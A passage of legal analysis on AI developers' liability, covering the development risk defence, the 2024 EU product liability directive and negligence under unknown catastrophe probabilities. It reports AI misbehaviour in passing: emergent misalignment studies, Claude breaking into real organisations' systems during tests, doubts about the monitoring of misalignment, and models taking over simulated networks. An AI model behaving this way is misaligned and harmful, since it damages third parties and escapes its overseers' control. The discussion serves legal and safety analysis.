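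Justice Broussard pointed out a way around the defence. California lets some claimants prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. What scientists could have known may then be irrelevant, because the consumer's expectations don't depend on it. The majority left the point open. It could matter in the San Francisco cases against OpenAI, because an ordinary user presumably expects a chatbot not to encourage suicide, and a jury could find that expectation reasonable without hearing what OpenAI's engineers could have discovered. The *Anderson* defence would still apply to claims based on a missing warning.

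### The most advanced knowledge anyone could reach

The EU's first product liability directive, in 1985, made manufacturers liable without fault, but its development risk defence let them escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not enable anyone to discover the defect. Critics pointed out that this defence might have protected the makers of thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects around 1960. That disaster was one of the reasons Europe wanted stricter liability. Supporters thought companies would develop fewer new products without the defence. The directive let each country drop it.

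Britain worded the defence more leniently in the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A manufacturer could escape liability if "a producer of products of the same description" might not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued because it thought this brought back negligence by seeming to compare the company with its competitors. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because no British court had yet read the Act that way. But it held that the trade's practices and safety standards are irrelevant, as is what the particular company knew. A court looks at the most advanced knowledge in existence and presumes that the company had it.

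The Court conceded only that the knowledge must have been accessible. Its legal adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. A European manufacturer could hardly be blamed for missing it. But he thought a risk was no longer unforeseeable once even one scientist had published the opinion that the product might be dangerous, provided the publication was accessible.

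AI developers would rarely benefit from the Manchurian exception. Researchers post most of their findings online, in English, often within days. The main knowledge that outsiders can't access is held inside the companies. If one developer discovers a dangerous behaviour and keeps it secret, a rival can fairly say that it had no access to the discovery, but the first developer can't claim that the behaviour was impossible to discover.

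### The infected blood

The most important English case on the defence is *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Transfusions had infected 114 people with hepatitis C. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis they could not identify. But scientists isolated the virus only at the end of the 1980s, and nobody could tell which bags were infected until there was a test. The blood authorities argued that the defect in each infected bag therefore could not have been discovered.

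Mr Justice Burton rejected this. In his view, the defence protects a manufacturer from liability for a danger that nobody knows about. A product that occasionally goes wrong might qualify for it until someone recognises the problem. Once accessible knowledge shows that some of its products will have a particular defect, a manufacturer that keeps supplying them does so at its own risk, even if it can't identify the defective ones. He thought that a supplier in this position should accept responsibility for the injuries, through insurance or in some other way.

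This was harsh on the blood authorities, who could not stop supplying blood. An Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result in 1999, in a case about a patient who caught HIV from a transfusion. It found the blood defective but accepted the development risk defence, because the donor had given blood so soon after becoming infected that no test could detect the virus. The Court of Justice has not decided which court was right.

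### What the 2024 directive changes

The new EU rules keep the defence but extend the time over which a court measures knowledge. Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* protects a company that proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered when the product reached the market or entered service, "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply software updates, directly or through somebody else.

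Suppose a developer launches a chatbot on its own servers in February 2027. In June researchers report a danger that nobody could have discovered in February, and in September the chatbot injures a user in the way they described. Under the 1985 directive the developer would have a defence, because only what could be known in February counts. Under the new directive, what was known in June should count too, because the developer could still update the chatbot in September, so the defence should fail. If the injury had happened in April, the defence would probably succeed.

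The developer might argue that the word "or" lets it choose whichever date suits it, but that reading would make the reference to control almost pointless and fits poorly with the directive's preamble, which mentions only the period of control. Read literally, the definition of control may still cover a company that has published a model's weights, because the company can supply an update even though it can't make anyone install it.

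Manufacturers can also normally escape liability if a defect probably arose after they sold the product, but not if it comes from software under their control, including the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. However, a court cannot find a product defective merely because a better version came out later, so releasing a safer model does not by itself make a developer's old one defective.

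### Help with proof

The defence matters only once the claimant has established a defect and its causal link to the injury. That is difficult when the product is a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand, so Articles 9 and 10 make it easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use. The second presumption resembles the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, except that it concerns the product and not the developer's care. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

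The broadest presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure. If the claimant also shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If a developer pleads that nobody can explain what its model did, that might support a development risk defence, but it would also help the claimant show that proof was excessively difficult.

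The directive covers only defective products. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

### Where the defence is unavailable

Article 18 lets countries exclude the development risk defence. A country that already excludes it can continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country can also create a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of products, and the exclusion must be proportionate and in the public interest. The country must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try to remove the defence for medical chatbots, for example.

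According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether. Hungary restricts it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Germany keeps the defence, with an existing exception for genetically engineered products. If a chatbot injured one user in Helsinki and another in Berlin, the developer could use the defence only against the Berlin user.

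In the late summer of 2026, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the laws needed to implement the directive. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's parliament passed its law in October and that it takes effect on 9 December. Nicolas adds that courts will still have to work out when a software error leads to compensation. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but judges must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

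The EU corrected the starting date to 8 December 2026 in May. The original text said 9 December, while the old directive covered products marketed before that day, so neither clearly covered a product launched on 9 December. Models marketed earlier stay under the 1985 rules, but it is less clear which rules apply when a developer updates one so heavily that it is arguably a new product.

### A failure nobody had seen

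*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported a result that few researchers had expected. A model trained to write computer code with hidden security flaws began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, praising dictators and giving users dangerous advice. Suppose a company had trained a model this way in 2024, perhaps to produce exercises for computer security students, and the model had told a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills.

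In an English negligence case, the company would have a strong defence. In 1947, a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Nobody knew at the time that this could happen. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the court held that the hospital was not negligent, and Lord Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A court should likewise not expect a company in 2024 to have read a paper from 2025. The company would also have a good argument under *Feldman* and *Anderson*, but none under *Beshada*.

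The European defence would be harder to establish, assuming the directive covers injuries caused by what a chatbot writes. The company has to prove that the defect could not be discovered; proving that nobody had predicted it is not enough. Betley and colleagues discovered the bad behaviour by asking the model simple questions, which any developer could have done in 2024. On eight questions they had selected, one version of the model gave bad answers about a fifth of the time.

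The company would reply that it could ask a model an unlimited number of questions, and that the researchers had picked ones that brought out the behaviour. If a defect counts as discoverable whenever some test would have revealed it, the defence would almost never succeed for software, because a tester who happens to type the right words can find almost any flaw. A court could reasonably ask whether the knowledge of the time gave a developer some reason to run the test. A developer needs no special reason to check a newly trained model with a few hundred ordinary conversations. The defence would therefore probably fail here, though it would be more likely to succeed if the bad behaviour appeared only after an obscure phrase that nobody had reason to try.

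### A known failure that nobody can predict

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a small child, and the chatbot makes up a dose ten times too high. Everyone in the field knows that language models sometimes make up facts, but nobody can predict which answers will be wrong. The developer argues that, given the state of scientific knowledge, it could not have found this error before the parent did.

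This is very close to the blood authorities' argument. They knew that some bags would infect patients but couldn't tell which, and the developer knows that some of its chatbot's answers will be dangerous but can't tell which. It may even know the rate. If the chatbot answers ten million questions about doses a year and makes one dangerous mistake per million answers, the developer can expect ten such mistakes a year. If each costs $500,000 in compensation, it can set aside $5 million, or fifty cents per answer. On Burton's reasoning, a company that can do this calculation knows the danger. It has chosen to sell a product with a known defect rate, and it can insure against the consequences.

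The developer's best reply is that an infected bag of blood was a faulty item among good ones, whereas every user of the chatbot gets the same model, and occasional errors are a property of the whole design. The court should therefore ask whether the model as a whole is as safe as people are entitled to expect. In the blood case, the public did not know about the infections and expected clean blood, but chatbot companies tell their users that the answers may be wrong. If the court accepts that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect chatbot, the product isn't defective and the developer doesn't need the defence.

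English law has moved somewhat in the developer's favour. Burton thought it irrelevant to defectiveness that the blood authorities could not have avoided the infections. Judges in two later cases about artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), disagreed and said a court may consider whether the manufacturer could have avoided the risk.

But a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes does little to help a parent judge whether to trust a confident answer about a dose, and it gives the child no warning at all. A court could easily find that people are entitled to expect a chatbot to get a common dose right or decline to answer. The developer would then need the development risk defence, and would struggle to distinguish its case from the blood case.

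The remaining argument concerns how broadly to describe the danger. A claimant can always find a description under which the danger was known, such as "AI models make mistakes", and if that were enough, no AI company could ever use the defence. The defence should therefore fail only if the existing knowledge was specific enough to tell an expert what to look for. "Chatbots sometimes invent doses" is specific enough, but "AI can behave unpredictably" is not, and it would be unfair to use such a general statement against the company that trained its model on flawed code.

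A developer might also worry that it will later lose the defence for any risk it describes in a system card. This gives it only a weak reason to publish less, because European courts consider all accessible knowledge, whoever holds it. Once outside researchers have described the same failure, the developer gains nothing by having kept quiet.

In the United States, the developer of the medicine chatbot would do better to argue that a safer design was not feasible. It knew that models invent facts, so *Anderson* would not help it, but it could say that nobody has built a useful model that never invents them. The parent would then have to name a safer design that was available at the time, such as a program that checks each dose against a published table before the answer appears.

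## Judging risks whose probability nobody knows

The company behind the medicine chatbot could count its dangerous answers and work out a rate, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose that an AI model might cause a disaster costing $200 billion, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the three safety regimes, and that a $150 million measure would remove the whole risk. If the chance of the disaster is one in a million, the expected loss is $200,000 and the measure is a waste of money. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $2 billion and the developer should take the measure. Sensible experts might defend either estimate, even though the second is ten thousand times the first.

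Judges dealt with unknown probabilities long before AI. How they treat a defendant depends a good deal on why it didn't know the probability.

### Dangers nobody could foresee

Negligence law requires people to guard only against harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the contaminated anaesthetic case, the hospital could have dyed the disinfectant blue to show any leak into the ampoules. Dye costs almost nothing, so Hand's formula would probably have required it if the risk had been known. But nobody yet suspected the invisible cracks, so a reasonable anaesthetist would have put the probability of a leak at zero, and the hospital won.

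A defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not. In the same way, a developer that tests an agent in a sealed environment can be liable if it should have foreseen that the agent might get out, even if it could not have foreseen which software flaw the agent would use.

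### Dangers foreseen without a number

In August 1947 a visiting batsman at a Manchester cricket ground hit a ball over the fence into the street, where it struck Bessie Stone outside her house. The top of the fence stood seventeen feet above the pitch, and she was about a hundred yards from the batsman. Players had hit the ball into the road perhaps six times in some thirty years, and nobody there had been hurt. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951) the House of Lords held that the club was not negligent. The club could foresee that a ball might one day hit someone, but the risk was so small that a reasonable person could ignore it.

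Under *Bolton*, people may ignore a risk if they have good reason to think it is tiny. The club had thirty years of cricket to show that the risk was small, and the worst likely outcome was one injured passer-by. A developer who cites *Bolton* to argue that an AI catastrophe is just as unlikely has no such record for a new model, and the harm could be enormous. The reasoning in *Bolton* doesn't cover ignoring a risk of unknown size.

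The Privy Council, a court in London that then heard appeals from Australia, narrowed the excuse further in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967). In 1951 the *Wagon Mound*'s crew let a lot of furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were at work, caught fire and damaged two ships. The evidence was that such oil is very hard to light on water, so a competent ship's engineer would have thought a fire possible but very unlikely. Lord Reid, who had also sat in *Bolton*, said that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only if he has a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, since spilling the oil was an offence and wasted the oil.

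(In an earlier case about the same fire, the wharf's owner had lost because the court found that nobody could have foreseen it. The owner had been in an awkward position, since its own welders had lit the oil. If it had argued that the danger was obvious, it would have accused itself.)

In Hand's terms, the burden of the precaution (B) was zero or less, so any real probability of harm was enough to require it, and nobody had to estimate that probability. Many AI precautions impose almost as little burden. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). If one of those chats had contributed to an attack, a court would hardly have needed to know how likely that was. Anthropic had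 already built the filters and was using them elsewhere, so extending them should have added little burden, unless the contractors' work required unfiltered answers.

### Dangers nobody looked for

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969 and died of the diseases it caused before his case came to trial. The manufacturers argued that they couldn't have known of the danger to insulation workers during most of those years. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how their products affected the workers who installed them. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against the manufacturers. It held each one to the knowledge of an expert and required each to test its products, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved".

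*Borel* and *Roe* are consistent because the anaesthetists in *Roe* had no clue that would have led them to examine the glass, while the asbestos companies in *Borel* knew that their workers breathed the dust all day and that asbestos had made factory workers ill.

An AI company can have the evidence in its own files without knowing it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three occasions on which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These showed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly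 481 million transcripts by computer, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for searching transcripts and publishing what it found. Its search also showed that a developer can check hundreds of millions of transcripts within weeks. A developer that never checks would now struggle to persuade a court that it couldn't have known what its own models had done.

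### What evidence there is for AI

Most probabilities reported in newspapers are personal judgments. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has given figures of 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50% (both quoted in Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Other experts avoid figures. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for example, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

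Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data supports such numbers. This would be a serious problem in an American federal court, where an expert's opinion must rest on a reliable method. The numbers are also too broad. They cover everything that every AI company might do over many years, whereas a court needs to know the risk from one company's model and how much of that risk one measure would have removed.

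The most relevant public evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the models the company had by 15 July for three dangers: models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment), AI research that speeds up because AI does it, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument on misalignment consists of claims graded by likelihood. For example, Anthropic thinks it "unlikely" that its models have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

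Those words are hard to put into Hand's formula. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean one in twenty and another to mean one in ten thousand. For a $200 billion harm, the expected loss would be $10 billion on the first reading and $20 million on the second. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as the models grow.

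METR's review of the misalignment section followed in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

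The review has limits as evidence. METR calls it relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters as much as its agreement. An extra safeguard on a model too weak to cause a catastrophe removes little risk, so the developer isn't careless to leave it out. If the risk had been low because the safeguards worked, the developer would have needed to keep them. A developer that quotes only METR's conclusion would give a jury the impression that its precautions had kept the risk low.

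More access did not produce a number either. In November, after seeing a great deal of private data, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. A court could order a company to hand over such material in a lawsuit, but the judge would face the same ambiguity.

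### Posner's reversed calculation

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic study of law, suggested a way round the missing number in *Catastrophe* (2004). If society spends the right amount on preventing a disaster, the spending should roughly equal the expected loss, so B = P × L. Dividing both sides by L gives

P = B ÷ L

A government that knows its spending and can estimate the loss can therefore work out the probability its spending implies. It can then ask whether anyone believes the real probability is that low.

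A lawyer could use this calculation effectively in cross-examination. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on preventing the $200 billion disaster. That spending makes sense only if no further measure is worth its cost, and it implies that the disaster has a probability of about one in 20,000. If the developer's own engineers privately put the risk at one in a hundred, its lawyers will find the budget hard to defend.

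The same division gives a break-even point for any measure. The $150 million measure is worth taking if the chance of disaster exceeds $150 million ÷ $200 billion, or about one in 1,300. If it removed only half the risk, the break-even point would double to about one in 670. An expert who can't estimate the probability may still be able to say whether it is above or below the break-even point.

Posner's main example shows why this is safer than calculating forwards. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had built a collider to smash gold nuclei together, and some people feared that the collisions might create a strangelet, a speck of strange matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed a one-in-ten-million chance each year that this would happen. The expected loss was therefore $60 million a year,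 which he thought a serious objection to the collider.

But he had chosen both figures. Had he assumed a chance of one in 500 million, the expected loss would have been only $1.2 million. His $600 trillion figure also valued each of the six billion people then alive at about $100,000. At today's official American value of $14.2 million per life, and with his original probability, the expected loss would be about $8.5 billion a year. A judge who had to choose among these results would learn very little from them.

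Reversing the calculation shows how likely a disaster would have to be to justify closing the collider, which is a threshold physicists can compare with their evidence. Suppose that closing it would have cost $120 million a year in lost research. With Posner's figure of $600 trillion for the loss from a disaster, closure was worthwhile only if the annual chance of disaster exceeded one in five million. Physicists had some evidence about that chance, because heavy cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon in similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it.

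AI has no equivalent of the Moon. When experts' estimates range from one in a million to one in a hundred, a break-even point of one in 1,300 falls within that range, so the reversed calculation doesn't settle whether the developer had a duty to take the precaution. It is still useful because it shows exactly what the two sides disagree about.

### Sunstein's precautionary principle

The law professor Cass Sunstein has long criticised the strongest versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. He argues that precautions carry risks too, so a rule against all risk forbids everything, including precautions. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he defends a narrower version for disasters.

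If regulators can estimate the probability, Sunstein would have them start from the expected loss, add the knock-on effects of a disaster, such as panic and economic disruption, and then pay something extra for safety, as a family does when it pays more for home insurance than it expects to get back in claims. English workplace safety law produces a similar margin. If a developer had to spend up to ten times the expected harm, the break-even probability for the $150 million measure would fall from one in 1,300 to one in 13,000.

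If regulators can't estimate the probability at all, Sunstein thinks they may sometimes use a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case without the measure is a $200 billion disaster, while the worst case with it is a wasted $150 million, so under this rule the developer should take the measure.

On its own, however, maximin would also require a measure costing $199 billion, even if the disaster were almost impossible. Sunstein therefore argues that regulators should consider what the precaution costs and what else the money could do, and that they shouldn't use maximin where the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. Many AI precautions carry that risk. For example, withholding a model that finds security flaws may keep it from criminals, but may also leave hospitals unable to repair their systems before someone attacks them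 with a rival's model. Both options then have a terrible worst case, so maximin doesn't clearly favour either.

Sunstein wrote for regulators, who can compare many dangers and set one policy in advance, whereas a jury judges with hindsight. Without firm limits on cost, maximin would therefore make almost any missing precaution look negligent to a jury.

### Weitzman and the loss without limit

The economist Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), shows that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a possible catastrophe has no upper limit.

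Suppose the height of a river's annual flood follows a bell curve. If an engineer knows the true average and spread, the chance of a flood five standard deviations above average is about one in 3.5 million. But if he has to estimate both from only ten years of records, he may have underestimated the spread. Once he allows for this, the chance of a flood five standard deviations above average, by his estimates, is about one in 2,000. Statisticians call the result a fat tail, which means that the probability of extreme events falls much more slowly with their size than it would under a bell curve.

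The next step in the argument is that losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. In the standard formula Weitzman used, the harm from each further dollar lost grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman then multiplied the size of each possible loss by its probability and added up the results. The table illustrates this with invented figures. A $1 billion loss has a 1% chance in both the thin tail and the fat tail. Each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a hundred times less likely in the thin tail, but only five times less likely in the fat tail.

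| Loss | Chance, thin tail | Expected loss, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Expected loss, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 0.2% | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 0.0001% | $100,000 | 0.04% | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001% | $10,000 | 0.008% | $80 million |

The thin-tail column adds up to about $11 million however far it continues. The fat-tail column doubles with every row, so its total grows without limit and comes mostly from the least likely disasters, which people know least about.

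Hand's formula doesn't work when the expected loss is infinite. A measure that removes a thousandth of an infinite loss still prevents an infinite amount of loss, so B is always smaller than the benefit. The developer would have to take every measure anyone can name, including hiring a second safety team, then a third, and never training the model. The formula can't rank these measures either, because each one prevents the same infinite amount of loss.

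The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only in special conditions, when the tail is fat enough and people's dislike of ruin grows without limit. The second condition implies that society would give up almost everything it has to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and no society behaves like that. He also argued that governments can learn as evidence arrives and change course before the worst happens.

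Nordhaus's argument is the stronger one for courts. A court values harm in money, and under the method American agencies use, even human extinction would have a finite value, about $114 quadrillion for eight billion people at $14.2 million each. Weitzman knew that a cap makes the sum finite, but he argued that the answer then depends on where the economist sets the cap, and Nordhaus's reply does not refute this. With a cap of $114 quadrillion, removing even a one in a billion chance of extinction is worth $114 million. A claimant who describes a frightening enough scenario could still justify almost any precaution, because nobody can show that the chance of it is smaller than one in a billion.

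Courts can guard against this by refusing to consider a probability without evidence. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, Lord Reid required a real risk, one that a reasonable person wouldn't dismiss as far-fetched. That test is vague, but it makes the claimant show some way the harm could happen before anyone multiplies its probability by a very large loss.

Nordhaus's point about learning applies less well to AI releases that can't be undone. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't later recall them, so it has less reason to wait for better evidence before taking precautions.

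### Investigation as a precaution

*Borel* suggests a more practical fix. If a company doesn't know the probability, the precaution it left out may be the research needed to find it, and that research has its own B, P and L.

Suppose the developer's experts are 95% sure that the chance of the $200 billion disaster is one in a million, but think there is a 5% chance that it is really one in a hundred. A $5 million study would show which is right. The developer has three options:

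| Option | Spending on safety | Expected loss from the disaster | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $100.2 million | $100.2 million |
| Take the $150 million measure now | $150 million | $0 | $150 million |
| Study first, then take the measure only if the risk is high | $12.5 million on average | $0.2 million | $12.7 million |

Hand's formula doesn't require a developer to take the measure without a study, because doing so costs more than it saves. But a developer that did nothing would still be careless for skipping a study that would have saved over $87 million on average. Even if the study had only a 50% chance of detecting a high risk, the expected total cost would be about $59 million, well below the cost of doing nothing.

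The court still needs a sense of how plausible the high estimate is, but only a very rough one. A perfect study is worth $5 million if the chance that the high estimate is right is more than about one in 370. A few worrying test results, or serious disagreement among the company's own experts, should easily be enough to show that the chance is that high.

Negligence law is poorly suited to enforcing this duty. Many American courts don't treat a failure to test as a separate wrong, because a test prevents nothing unless somebody acts on the result. The claimant therefore faces the same causation problem as the Raine family does over OpenAI's shortened testing. If the company never ran the test, the best evidence of what it would have found may not exist.

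Ramakrishnan expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover those risks. He concludes that regulation is needed alongside liability, with a government body or a neutral expert checking that developers are doing the research.

Something similar happened in Japan's nuclear industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the industry's governance before the 2011 Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". The companies followed their formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. If courts treat research as a precaution in its own right, a company that avoids investigating a danger also takes a legal risk, although a smaller one than it should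 be.

Developers can't easily say that outside investigation is impracticable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment of the dangers from AI agents inside their own companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A sufficient investigation is harder to define. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She argues that companies and outside investigators should publish much more of their underlying evidence. This would also help courts, because an expert witness could then test a company's conclusion instead of taking it on trust.

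### Measures a court can still judge

A court that can only put the probability within a range can still test each measure against the whole range. The measures in the table below all address the $200 billion disaster, and their costs and effects are invented. The last column gives the break-even chance for each measure taken alone.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking if the chance of disaster exceeds |
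|---|---|---|---|
| Close an internet connection that a test doesn't need | $10,000 | 10% | 1 in 2 million |
| Monitor the agents working inside the company | $10 million | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| The $150 million measure | $150 million | All | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Cancel the model | $4 billion | All | 1 in 50 |

If the evidence supports any chance between one in a million and one in a hundred, the developer has to close the connection, whichever estimate is right. It doesn't have to cancel the model, at least under Hand's formula. With a disproportion factor of ten, it would have to cancel if the chance were above one in 500, which is within the range. Most negligence cases about AI may concern measures like closing the connection, because claimants' lawyers look for the cheapest precaution that would have prevented the harm.

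The formula can't show whether the developer owed the two measures in the middle, and an expert who offers a precise probability is probably guessing. The court has to look instead at how the developer made its decision. A developer that avoided research, or used a low probability when setting its safety budget and a high one when asking the government for money, has a weak case. If the developer investigated seriously, took the cheap measures and could honestly defend its estimate when it made the decision, a court shouldn't call it negligent merely because the disaster happened. The victims would then recover nothing in negligence, which is one of the main arguments for making developers pay without proof of fault.

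## Judging precautions when capabilities change within months

Negligence law judges a choice by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, as the court did in *Roe*, so whether a developer could honestly defend its estimate of a risk depends on when it made the estimate. A developer's knowledge of its models can change several times between a launch and the first lawsuit.

### The dates a court can choose

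A developer makes safety decisions throughout a model's life. Ramakrishnan distinguishes between the training of a baseline model, later training that strengthens its abilities, the company's own use of the model, and its release. Before training, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Afterwards it can test the model, watch it at work inside the company, and then learn from customers. Every update partly restarts this process. A developer that runs the model on its own servers also decides each month to keep it running, even if nobody formally discusses the decision.

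Claimants can choose which of these dates to base their case on. Suppose a company launches a model in March after careful tests suggest that it can't break into a computer network. In July the company gives the model better tools, and in August customers report that it has got into systems they thought were secure. In October a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital. The hospital has a weak case against the decision to launch, but a strong case that the company should have suspended the new tools in August.

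Some developers revisit their precautions before a release. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a user gives it only a goal. In response, OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. If OpenAI had kept the precautions it designed for a weaker model, the announcement would have shown when the company knew they might be inadequate.

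### How long a safety finding lasts

Some of the best measurements of this change come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that testers build for models to attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

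AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

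The conditions favoured the models, whose cyber safeguards AISI had switched off. Zorz (2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*) adds that the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, one important Windows defence was off, and the systems lacked recent security fixes. A fault in the router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

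How much these conditions matter depends on the precaution in dispute. If a claimant says that OpenAI should have restricted the public version of the model, a test without safeguards greatly overstates the risk. But such a test is appropriate if the claimant says that OpenAI guarded the model's weights badly, because a thief can remove the safeguards.

In April a developer could fairly have told a court that nobody had shown a model could take over a well-defended network. By December the developer of a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could no longer say this. The developer of a weaker model still might, since OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time. Astra's results don't seem to depend on a larger token budget, because its median run used 73 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while AISI had allowed Mythos Preview 100 million.

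A finding can also go out of date even if nobody changes the model. AISI has shown that models can do harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A developer that tested its model with little computing power in April may therefore have underestimated what a criminal willing to use more could do with the same model in October.

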